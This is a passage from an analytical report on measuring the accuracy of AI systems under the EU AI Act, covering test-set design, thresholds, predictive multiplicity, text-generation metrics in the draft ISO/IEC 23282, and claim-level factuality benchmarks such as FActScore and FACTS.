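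The test set also has to resemble the patients. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen properties, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once takes a very large dataset. Methods that need less data can preserve the proportions of each property separately and still get combinations wrong, such as the share of Black women. If only 2 of the 20 melanomas belong to patients with dark skin and the detector misses one, its recall for this group is 50%, with an interval from 9% to 91%. Annex IV requires providers to report accuracy by group, but an authority that receives this figure would learn almost nothing about how well the detector works for patients with dark skin.

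When several photographs come from one patient, the developer also has a reason to divide the data by patient rather than by photograph, because the clinic will use the detector on new patients. Another common technique is bootstrapping. The tester draws thousands of new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats, and measures how much the score varies. This gives a reasonable estimate of random variation, but it can't show how the detector performs on patients missing from the original data.

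Davenport also raises the problem of "teaching to the test". He compares it with the diesel scandal, in which carmakers essentially programmed cars to recognise the emissions test. A developer that knows the test photographs can tune its detector to them, perhaps without meaning to, and a confidence interval does not correct for this.

### Setting the bar and answering for it

*Article 9* of the European Commission's text requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. "Prior" means that a provider cannot run the test, see a recall of 90% and then decide that 90% is enough. The Article does not explain "probabilistic", but one plausible reading is that the provider should account for uncertainty, for example by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the threshold. If the threshold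 for recall is 80%, a detector that finds 18 of 20 melanomas fails because its interval starts at 70%, while one that finds 180 of 200 passes because its interval starts at 85%.

The obvious way to set the required accuracy is to compare the detector with doctors. Doctors differ, so the provider has to decide whether to match the average dermatologist or the best one. The required accuracy also depends on the detector's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if their general practitioner notices something. In their view, a detector that replaces the yearly check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements the general practitioner could be less accurate and still be worth having. They also mention that people find it hard to contest an AI system's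 decision, which could justify requiring higher accuracy from the system than from a human. If the procedure is entirely new, there is nothing to compare it with, and the provider has to judge directly how much harm is acceptable.

Article 9 requires measures that reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges. In practice the provider does, since the risk management duties fall on it. Article 9 doesn't oblige the provider to ask patients or dermatologists where they would set the cut-off. For a melanoma detector, unlike the benefits tool, an outside assessment body can examine the provider's judgement before sale. Market surveillance authorities can challenge the provider later and impose fines of up to €15 million. If the provider lets hospitals adjust the cut-off, the hospitals make part of the judgement, and the provider would presumably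 have to test and declare the accuracy at every setting it allows.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to leave such judgements to providers, and sensibly ask providers to document the reasons for their choices as well as the statistics. Using the penalty formula, a provider could state that its cut-off is the best one only if a missed melanoma is between 10 and 418 times as bad as a false alarm, and explain why it believes the ratio falls in that range.

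### Equally accurate detectors, different patients

Two detectors can have identical scores and still classify many patients' moles differently. Suppose each misses 2 melanomas and raises 182 false alarms, so both have 98.2% accuracy and 90% recall. If their errors don't overlap, they classify 2 + 2 + 182 + 182 = 368 moles differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A patient whose melanoma was missed could fairly complain that the company could have sold the other detector, which scored just as well and would have caught it.

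Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a way to measure this. The developer trains many models and keeps those whose accuracy is within a margin ε of the best one. This collection is called the Rashomon set, written R. For each person x, the conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority:

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / |R|,

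where n₁ models predict one label, n₀ predict the other, and |R| is the number of models in the set. If 120 of 200 models label a mole "melanoma" and 80 label it "benign", its conflict ratio is 80/200 = 0.4. The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ.

Nobody can list every good model of a complex type, so the authors trained a limited number with different settings and different random samples of the training data. They tested this shortcut on decision trees, a simple type of model for which another algorithm can find every good one. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, at least one of 500 models disagreed with the rest for about 48% of the people, close to the 52% for the full set of more than two million models.

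Another experiment used artificial data in which half of the cases had their labels mixed at random, so no model could predict them reliably. Much of the resulting disagreement did not appear among models trained on the same data, but 200 models trained on different random samples approximated it well. A provider that retrained its detector on the same photographs with new random settings would therefore probably underestimate the disagreement.

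The figures of 48% and 52% sound more alarming than they should, because a person is counted if even one model disagrees. They also depend on ε, the margin within which a model qualifies as comparably good. In an experiment on US employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time and ε was 0.1, so a model that was right only 67.6% of the time still qualified. Few companies would consider selling such a model. A narrower margin could make the disagreement look smaller, but the Act gives no guidance on how to choose one.

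Annex IV calls for the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", and Article 13 has a similar clause. From this wording, Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that the Act requires providers to report performance for individuals as well as for groups. Ordinary accuracy is of little use for an individual, because a detector is either right or wrong about one mole, and nobody yet knows which is true for a new patient. The conflict ratio can be calculated without the correct answer, so the researchers suggest that providers give deployers a tool that calculates it for every person affected. They also suggest that deployers involve a human when conflict is high, though they acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act requires of deployers.

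Their reading is possible but somewhat strained. A provider can't test its detector on patients it has never met, and, as the authors admit, the Act has no criteria for selecting individuals. "Specific persons" may just mean particular kinds of people. The proposal is useful even if their reading of the law is wrong, because a conflict ratio of 0.4 is a good reason to have a dermatologist look at the mole. A ratio of 0 is less informative. If the training photographs contained almost no melanomas on dark skin, all 200 models might wrongly classify one as benign.

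### How "accuracy" came to allow other metrics

The AI Act never mentions precision or recall, so a provider might wonder whether it may declare them. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) examines this question for a different EU law, which requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated content moderation tools. The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy either, so the paper turns to the AI Act as a parallel law and traces its use of the word to an expert group that advised the Commission.

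In 2020 the AI HLEG published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a checklist that organisations could use to assess their own AI systems. Its glossary informally defines accuracy as the fraction of predictions a model got right, and adds that the choice of metric depends on the task. A footnote that Wei and colleagues quote describes accuracy as "only one performance metric", perhaps not the most appropriate one, and allows F1 and the numbers of false positives and false negatives as alternatives.

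A footnote in a voluntary checklist is weak legal authority, and a later law is an odd guide to the meaning of an earlier one. But for the AI Act, the point no longer depends on the footnote, because both Article 15(3) and the Commission's standardisation request allow for several metrics. The history mainly shows that the broad meaning existed early on. That meaning lets providers use better metrics but does not require them to, and Wei and colleagues worry that platforms will report whichever metric suits them best.

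They demonstrate the risk with a filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords. On a dataset of 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of them toxic, the filter was nearly 95% accurate. But its precision was 58% and its recall only 33%, so it left two thirds of the toxic comments online. They link the two kinds of error to different fundamental rights. A false positive removes lawful speech, which interferes with freedom of expression, while a false negative leaves discriminatory content online. If a platform reports only its accuracy or F1 score, readers can't tell which of the two rights it is sacrificing.

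A law that used precision and recall would also have to specify the ground truth (what counts as a violation) and the test set. A platform could measure recall against illegal content or against its own rules, and over all visible posts or only those that users have reported. Labelling can also be expensive. To estimate how often a filter misses a violation to within 20% of a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a platform would need people to label about 96,000 randomly chosen posts. Sorting posts with a classifier first and then sampling from each band of scores saved between 15% and 42% of the labels on six Reddit forums.

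### From labels to generated text

A comment filter labels free text, whereas the benefits tool writes text. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the same choices often take more complex forms in tasks other than labelling.

The balance between metrics carries over fairly easily to the software company, which has to weigh false statements about a claimant against omissions, just as the detector's provider weighs false alarms against missed melanomas. The acceptance threshold also carries over, since the company can set it before the test.

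Confidence intervals also work as before once someone has graded the answers, and they matter most for rare, serious errors. If the company finds no serious error in 1,000 answers, the Wilson interval for the serious error rate still extends to about 0.4%. A tool that answers 100,000 questions a year could therefore make nearly 400 serious errors in that time. Choosing test data is harder than for moles, because it is unclear what a representative sample of caseworkers' questions would be.

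A tool that describes a household needs a new definition of error. A true positive could be a correct statement, a false positive an incorrect one, and a false negative a relevant fact that the tool omitted. True negatives would be all the false statements that the tool did not write, which nobody can count. Accuracy therefore can't be calculated for statements, although it can be for whole answers that a grader marks right or wrong. Precision, recall and F1 still work for statements because they don't use true negatives. If the file shows four household members and the tool correctly describes three without mentioning the adult son, its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%. But these figures depend on someone deciding what counts as one statement and which facts the answer should have contained.

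The conflict ratio has similar problems. It is defined for two possible labels, so anyone applying it to text must first decide when two differently worded answers agree. The software company also can't retrain a licensed language model 200 times, although it could compare answers from several models by different developers.

Davenport concludes from the Commission's definition of accuracy that the standards need "tasks" as well as "metrics". A detector has one task, but a language model may summarise a file, answer a question and draft a letter, and what counts as an error in one task may not count in another. Separate international documents are therefore being prepared for language systems, one to classify their tasks and one to define the metrics.

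## The draft international standard for evaluating language systems

ISO/IEC DIS 23282 is the international document that will define metrics for language systems. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, is writing it with ISO's committee on language and terminology. CEN and CENELEC propose to adopt the same text as a European standard. "DIS" stands for draft international standard, a late stage at which national standards bodies comment. According to DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026), the German comment period ran from 4 September to 4 November 2026, so the text can still change.

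ISO (2026) says the draft covers measuring the quality of a system's results "to assess its functional suitability", which roughly means how well the system does the job people need it for. This is close to the Commission's broad definition of accuracy, so the draft is an obvious place for the benefits tool's provider to look for a metric. However, using the draft would create no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited it.

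### From general metrics to 70 tasks

DIN sells the draft for €229.30 or more but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings in DIN's edition give this layout:

| Clause | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | Automated metrics | 19–33 |
| 6.3 | Human evaluation protocols | 33–36 |
| 6.4 | Quality criteria and error criteria | 36–39 |
| 7 | Methods for general types of task, such as categorising or ranking | 39–51 |
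| 8 | Methods for about 70 specific tasks | 51–114 |
| 9 | Systems with several components | 114–116 |
| 10 | Test data and computing resources | 116 |

A provider would probably start by looking up its task in clause 8. Question answering takes up about two pages, summarisation one, free and constrained text generation two each, and speaker recognition four. Many of the tasks, such as finding sentence boundaries or identifying the language of a text, are much older than today's language models.

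Clause 7 groups metrics by type of task. Writing an answer or a summary counts as "sequence generation", for which the headings list BLEU, several versions of ROUGE, perplexity, character and word error rates, BERTScore, and two versions of COMET. Most of these compare the system's text with a reference answer.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, measures how much of the system's text also appears in the reference. It counts single words and sequences of two, three and four words (n-grams), and combines the four shares:

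BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that match the reference. BP is a penalty for short texts, without which a system could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of. It is 1 if the text is longer than the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if the text has c words and the reference has a larger number, r. People usually multiply the result by 100.

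ROUGE, which comes from research on summarisation, instead measures how much of the reference the system reproduced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-N as the number of matching n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Both measure recall, and many evaluators combine them with precision into an F1 score.

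Suppose the reference answer for a benefits question is "The claimant is eligible from 1 March". One tool wrongly writes "The claimant is not eligible from 1 March". Its answer contains all seven reference words, so recall is 7/7. Seven of its eight words match, so precision is 7/8, and the ROUGE-1 F1 score is 2 × 7 / (7 + 8) = 0.93. Another tool correctly writes "Payment can begin on the first of March". Only "the" and "March" match, so its score is 2 × 2 / (7 + 8) = 0.27.

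The other overlap metrics make the same mistake:

| Metric | False answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, recall | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-1, F1 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, recall | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | 50 | 0 |

Davenport (2025), in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, quotes guidance from an earlier working draft of 23282 that people usually perceive translations with a BLEU score above 40 as high quality. The guidance is about translation, and BLEU works better on whole datasets than on single sentences. But a provider that applied the guidance to its benefits tool could be badly misled, because the false answer scores 50.

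Several reference answers per question help with paraphrases. If the caseworkers had also written "Payment can start on the first of March", and the scorer used the better match, the correct answer would get 0.88. The false answer would still get 0.93, because "not" counts as only one word however many references there are.

### Settings that change the score

Overlap scores also depend on technical settings. If the scorer is case-sensitive, "the" no longer matches "The" and the correct answer's score falls from 0.27 to 0.13. If the scorer first removes very common words, the score also depends on which words it removes. Many lists of such words include "not". With such a list, the false answer becomes identical to the reference and gets a perfect score.

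The working draft that Davenport quotes dealt with this by requiring evaluators to specify their settings. They had to report:

- how many references they used
- whether capital letters mattered
- how they split the text into words, or "tokens"
- whether they reduced words to their stems
- which elements they ignored

Under the draft standard, evaluators who used BLEU also had to report the maximum length of the word sequences and the method of averaging over a dataset. These are useful rules that an auditor can check.

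Aufrant (2022) argues for this kind of precision in *Is NLP Ready for Standardization?* In one study she cites, BLEU scores could differ by up to 1.8 points when only the way text was split into tokens changed, which was more than the gain from a major advance in machine translation. Even F1 can be ambiguous. In Aufrant's example, the same output from a system that looks for names in a text scores 60 if the evaluator counts labelled words and 0 if the evaluator counts complete names.

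Such differences have misled researchers too. In discourse parsing, which analyzes how the parts of a text relate, a new technique seemed to cut errors by 24% to 51%, depending on the metric. A later review found that some of the studies had averaged their scores differently. With consistent averaging, the technique cut errors by 11% and 16% on two metrics and increased them by 15% and 53% on the other two.

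A product may reach the score agreed in a contract with one version of a metric but not with another. Aufrant asks who should then judge whether the supplier has fulfilled the contract, and what happens if a regulation contains such a score. Shared software only partly solves the problem, since many users of one popular BLEU program failed to report which variant they had used. Aufrant also argues that a standard need not tie researchers to outdated metrics, because it can list several acceptable options and require people to declare which one they used.

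A declaration is only useful to readers who understand it. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports that the default ROUGE tokenizer discards Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE fails on Ukrainian text. Bulgarian, an official EU language, also uses Cyrillic. A provider in Bulgaria could name that tokenizer in its instructions, as the working draft required, and few caseworkers would realise that the ROUGE score was meaningless.

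### Metrics that compare meaning

BERTScore is designed to recognise paraphrases. A language model called BERT turns each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, that depends on the surrounding text. Tokens with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, so "begin" can get credit for matching "start". The metric pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the system's text and averages the similarities to get recall. It then matches the system's tokens to the reference in the same way to get precision, and combines the two into an F1 score. But the false answer about the claimant has a close match for every word in the reference, so it would probably score well on BERTScore too.

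COMET goes further by learning from people's assessments of translations. The regression version receives the original text, the translation and a reference translation, and predicts the score a person would give. The ranking version learns from pairs in which people preferred one translation to the other. A learned metric reflects only the kind of text and judgement it was trained on, so COMET may not detect a wrong date of eligibility. The software company could train a similar metric on caseworkers' ratings, but it would need thousands of rated answers and would then have to test the metric.

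Perplexity measures something else, namely how well a language model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens each time. A low value shows that the text is predictable for the model. It doesn't show that the text is true, since "The claimant is not eligible" is an entirely ordinary sentence. Perplexities are also hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens, and a company that licenses a model may not have access to the probabilities.

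### How well the scores match people's grades

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* repeats the usual view that BERTScore matches human judgments better than BLEU and ROUGE do, especially on paraphrases. Recent results are less clear. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compares automatic scores with grades from human reviewers who did not know who or what had written each solution. On 15 solutions by language models, the correlation with the reviewers' average grade was 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.59 for BERTScore (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). With so few solutions, the 95% interval for BERTScore runs from about 0.1 to 0.85, so ROUGE's higher correlation could easily be due to chance.

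ROUGE's result is somewhat firmer because the researchers could also calculate it for 30 solutions written by people. For all 45 solutions, the correlation was again 0.68, with an interval from about 0.5 to 0.8. This is better than one would expect from the example of the claimant, perhaps because a long legal solution that uses the expected terms is more likely to contain the expected reasoning. But ROUGE may not do as well on other material. On *BenGER*'s three collections of legal tasks, its correlations with a model judge's scores were 0.69, 0.52 and 0.25.

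A metric can also be good at comparing systems but poor at grading single answers. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) scored the output of nine models and compared the results with the ratings of a human annotator and a model judge. ROUGE-L's correlations with the two raters were between 0.73 and 0.93 when scores were averaged for each model, but only between 0.31 and 0.52 for individual outputs. BLEU restricted to single words did much worse, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.43 for whole models, and a measure of similarity in meaning had correlations between 0.28 and 0.67. ROUGE-L probably benefits from the highly standardised phrases used in air traffic control, which caseworkers' questions lack.

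This difference matters for Article 15. ROUGE-L might be enough for a company that mostly needs to know which of nine models is best, but a caseworker needs to know how often the tool is wrong, and no ROUGE score measures that.

Another problem with BERTScore is that nearly everything gets a high score. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 configurations of systems that continue stories. On a scale from 0 to 10, their BERTScores ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08, while the scores from a panel of three model judges ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. The judges are not a substitute for people, and they graded things that BERTScore doesn't measure, such as whether the story held together. Even so, a provider that declared "a BERTScore of 0.85" would give most buyers a far too favourable impression, because even the worst configuration in this test got 0.80.

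The provider could still use an automatic metric for the benefits tool, but would have to check it on the kind of question the tool answers. The Commission seems to call for the same check in its request, which requires providers to validate the effectiveness of their metrics. This normally takes many human ratings. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* explores a cheaper method, in which a language model produces synthetic data for testing metrics. For question answering in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, the method often ranked metrics much as human ratings did, with correlations above 0.9 in several configurations. The results for summaries and translations varied more. A provider could perhaps use the method to discard bad metrics early and have its caseworkers check only the rest.

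### Human ratings

The draft's clause on human evaluation lists four methods. One is the mean opinion score, the average of individual ratings. The other three (the diagnostic rhyme test, the modified rhyme test and MUSHRA) are listening tests for speech and audio, so they are useful for evaluating a synthetic voice but not a written answer about a claimant's household. The clause also has a general part on types of protocol, which may well contain more that applies to written text.

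A mean opinion score is easy to calculate but can hide a serious error. If an answer wrongly omits the adult son with a full-time job, and one caseworker gives it 1 out of 5 for that error while four others give it 5, the average is still a respectable 4.2.

Under the draft's separate clause on quality and error criteria, raters can assess qualities such as relevance and clarity, and count specific errors such as omissions or wrong amounts, instead of giving one overall mark. The provider could then declare that 2% of answers omit a relevant person and 1% overstate savings, which caseworkers would understand far better than a BLEU score of 38.

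Human evaluation needs rules as much as BLEU does. Aufrant cites a review of 20 years of text-generation research that found conflicting criteria, and she notes that researchers disagree on how much agreement between annotators is enough. If two caseworkers disagree in 15% of cases about whether an omission matters, the provider has to decide whether to train them better or accept that the question has no clear answer.

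### Calibration

No heading in the contents list mentions calibration error or semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's repeated answers to one question vary in meaning. One heading mentions "entropy", but it also covers mutual information, a standard way to compare two groupings of the same items, so it is very probably not about semantic entropy. The contents list shows only headings, so a paragraph on question answering could still deal with confidence.

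One pair of listed metrics does capture miscalibration, in speaker recognition. The detection cost function (DCF) weighs the two kinds of error by how often they can occur and how much harm they do:

DCF = C₁ × P × (share of genuine speakers rejected) + C₂ × (1 − P) × (share of impostors accepted),

where P is the proportion of genuine speakers and C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two errors. Suppose a benefits office recognises callers by voice, 90% of the callers are genuine, and accepting an impostor is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine caller. If the software's scores are well calibrated, the office can calculate the best cut-off in advance. At that cut-off the software rejects 2% of genuine callers and accepts 5% of impostors, so the actual cost is 0.9 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.068.

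The tester then tries every possible cut-off on the same calls. The best one rejects 4% of genuine callers and accepts 1% of impostors, for a minimum cost of 0.9 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.046. The difference of 0.022 is due to miscalibration. The software distinguished the voices well enough, but its scores led the office to the wrong cut-off.

The idea could apply to the benefits tool if the tool gave a confidence figure with each answer and caseworkers double-checked answers whose figure fell below a cut-off. However, the contents list includes detection costs under identification tasks but not under text generation. A provider that follows the headings would therefore find a way to measure miscalibration in voice identification but not in written answers.

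### Neighbouring projects

Several other ISO/IEC projects partly cover the same subject. *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (ISO/IEC 4213) covers systems that output a label, a number, a group or a recommendation. It is also a draft international standard and will replace a technical specification from 2022. It would apply to the toxic comment filter and to the part of a language system that only sorts documents.

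ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is closer to the benefits tool because it covers generative systems that take a text prompt and return text. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), Singapore proposed it as a standard method for benchmarking and red teaming. Benchmarking compares answers with fixed criteria, while in red teaming people or models try to provoke failures. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, notes that these systems' output is "less bounded and predictable" than that of other AI. But it excludes quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts, so a provider could presumably follow it with 50 test questions or 5,000. It relies on 23282 for evaluation methods.

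A third project, ISO/IEC 25590, *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, will cover how to measure the quality of what generative AI produces. It was at an early stage in February 2026. That same month, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that ISO and IEC had approved another project, 26200, on evaluating large language models. With so many documents, there is a real risk of conflicting advice. The proposal for 42119-8 acknowledges this risk and includes a commitment to coordinate with the group behind 23282.

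### Whether a list of tasks is enough

The best argument for task-specific metrics is still that what counts as an error differs between tasks. A summary of a claimant's file can omit her former employer's address, but omitting it from an answer to "Where did she work?" would be an error. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see task-specific documents as a possible way to address the limits of a general accuracy standard. Task-specific metrics also make products easier to compare, since two tools for the same task can report the same metric.

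Naming a task doesn't settle how to test it. Davenport's example is one of the simplest tasks, identifying the language of a text. The metrics are the ordinary ones for classification, but the difficulty depends on which languages the provider chooses. Davenport can distinguish English from French with five words, while American and British English are much harder to tell apart. In September 2025 the working group did not know how to specify the test texts and was inviting suggestions. Question answering is far more varied than language identification. The clause on test data and computing resources fits on one page, so it probably contains general principles rather than instructions for each task.

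The main objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks. People use the same model to translate a letter, explain a rule and draft a refusal, often in one conversation. The draft's 70 tasks cover many of these activities separately. But under "questions and dialogues", the contents list includes only question answering and generating multimedia content from prompts. It has no entry for conversations in which a later answer depends on an earlier mistake.

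Article 15 weakens this objection considerably, because it covers only systems with an intended purpose. The software company can list the tasks for which it sells the tool, such as finding dates, answering questions about income and summarising medical certificates, and test each one. It doesn't have to measure everything its licensed model can do.

Separate scores for each task still don't give the accuracy of the whole tool. If the tool reads a scanned payslip correctly 98% of the time, finds the right document 95% of the time and answers correctly from it 97% of the time, it gets all three steps right in about 90% of cases (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97), assuming the errors are independent. Clause 9 of the draft, which covers systems with several components, is therefore at least as important for the benefits tool as the pages on question answering.

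A standard also can't determine how accurate a system must be on a task that affects people's rights. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that a standard allows a clear distinction between compliant and non-compliant systems, while protecting fundamental rights usually requires weighing the circumstances of each case.

The list also has to match what caseworkers do. A few months after launch, a provider could sort a sample of real questions by task, then either test the tool on any task missing from the list or stop it from doing that task.

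## Checking long answers claim by claim

A caseworker who reads a ten-line answer about a claimant needs to know whether any of its statements are wrong, and metrics that count shared words can't show that. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a more direct method. It splits an answer into single claims, checks each claim against a chosen source, and reports the share that the source supports:

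score of an answer = supported claims / all claims.

A model's FActScore is the average over all the answers it gives. Questions that it declines to answer don't count.

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems to write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Single claims were a sensible unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

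Those systems are long obsolete, and biographies have become an easy test. With web browsing, five OpenAI models from 2025 had error rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on FActScore's prompts and two similar sets, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The method is still widely used, and several of its weaknesses remain.

### Where splitting and checking go wrong

Language models now split answers into claims quite reliably. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers, and only one misstated the answer. Another 13 (3.2%) were correct but made no sense on their own. For example, "He earned €1,400 in May" is impossible to check in a benefits file if the household includes a husband and an adult son. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two newer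 checkers that address this problem. DnDScore adds the context that claims need, and VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can also lose the link between them. Suppose the benefits tool writes "She resigned because her employer stopped paying her." The file shows that she resigned and that the payments stopped, so both claims pass. But if the payments stopped only after she resigned, the "because" is false, and that error could determine whether the authority penalises her for giving up her job.

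The number of claims is somewhat arbitrary too. "Her job at the bakery ended on 31 May" could be one claim or two (she worked at the bakery, and the job ended on 31 May). If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores 0% when counted as one claim and 50% when counted as two.

The results also depend on the source used to check the claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. Thirteen contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. For another seven, the annotators had to read the whole page, often finding that it didn't mention something it would be expected to mention if true. Five were subjective statements, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia contradicted itself.

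FActScore assumes that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps this assumption. Documents in benefit files often do conflict. If a contract gives a monthly wage of €1,900 and the latest payslip gives €1,750, either figure has support, so the provider needs a rule about which document prevails. A document may also be wrong. If an employer's letter contains a false date and the tool repeats it, the claim still counts as supported. That is a fair way to score a tool whose task is to answer from the file, but it means that some supported claims may be false.

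SAFE, a checker from 2024, replaced the fixed source with Google. For each claim, a language model wrote a search query and read the results five times, then decided whether the results supported the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search service returned only short snippets of each page. SAFE could therefore reject a true claim because the evidence was in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet was ambiguous.

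*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to a checker modelled on SAFE. But the checker's counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and only 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two agreed less about errors, which would matter most to a supervisory authority.

### Precision rewards short answers

FActScore measures precision, so a tool can score 100% by stating one safe fact and stopping. Declining difficult questions also raises the score, as does removing doubtful claims before anyone sees them, which is how conformal filtering works. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she became queen. They recommend reporting the average number of claims and the share of refusals next to the score.

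The test that introduced SAFE instead combined precision with a form of recall. For an answer with S supported claims,

recall at K = the smaller of S/K and 1,

where K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. F1@K is the usual F1 score, calculated from precision and this recall, and it is 0 if S is 0. With K = 10, an answer with five supported claims and no errors gets 0.67, while one with ten supported claims and one error gets 0.95.

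Accounting for recall as well as precision can reverse a ranking. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Haiku's figures imply a recall of about 61%, or roughly 39 of the 64 supported claims needed for full recall. Scores also depend heavily on K, the number of supported claims required, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 66.4 when K was 178.

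F1@K doesn't suit the benefits tool very well. The question "When did her last job end?" needs only one claim, so a K of 64 would be far too high. Recall at K also counts any supported claim, relevant or not. An answer with ten correct statements about the claimant and her two daughters gets full recall at K = 10, even if it leaves out the adult son with a full-time job.

A better approach is to list the facts that each answer must contain. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this in a test of questions about images. Human annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark the essential ones. An answer passes if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, but did both in only 44.1%. Gemini 3 Pro avoided contradictions less often (57.3%) but covered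 the essential facts more often (68.4%), and did both in 46.1%.

When Cheng and colleagues validated their automated judge, they set the threshold for coverage at half of the essential facts. A benefits provider would need a stricter rule, since an answer that names only three of four household members would pass this one.

### Checking against full documents

*HalluHard* tests whether models cite sources that support their claims. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation. For every subject except programming, a checker samples five claims per answer, opens the cited pages and PDFs, and determines whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

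Across the four subjects, the rate was 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search and 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search. The questions are deliberately hard and both models are about a year old, so these rates say little about how often today's models are wrong in ordinary use. The breakdown for research questions is more informative:

| Model | Faulty reference | Source does not support the claim |
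|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search fixed most of the faulty references but far fewer of the unsupported claims. If the benefits tool behaves similarly, it will usually cite a payslip that exists, and a caseworker who checks only that the payslip is in the file will miss most of the errors.

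For programming, Fan and colleagues judged whole answers rather than checking each claim separately, because an answer can define its own function and then use it. A checker that searches the web for that function alone will wrongly mark it as nonexistent.

FACTS Grounding, another part of the FACTS suite, is closer to what the benefits tool does. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each combining a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request and an instruction to use only that document. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or if it evades the request, for example by saying only that the company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell.

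In the second version, which Cheng and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. Newer models did not always score higher than their predecessors, so a provider that upgrades its model can't assume the new one will follow the file more closely. The test also avoids requests that need mathematics or expert knowledge, such as calculating a back payment, which needs both.

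These scores look much worse than claim-level scores partly because a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If every answer had ten claims and errors were independent, a model with 96.5% of its claims supported would pass on only 70% of its answers (0.965¹⁰ = 0.70).

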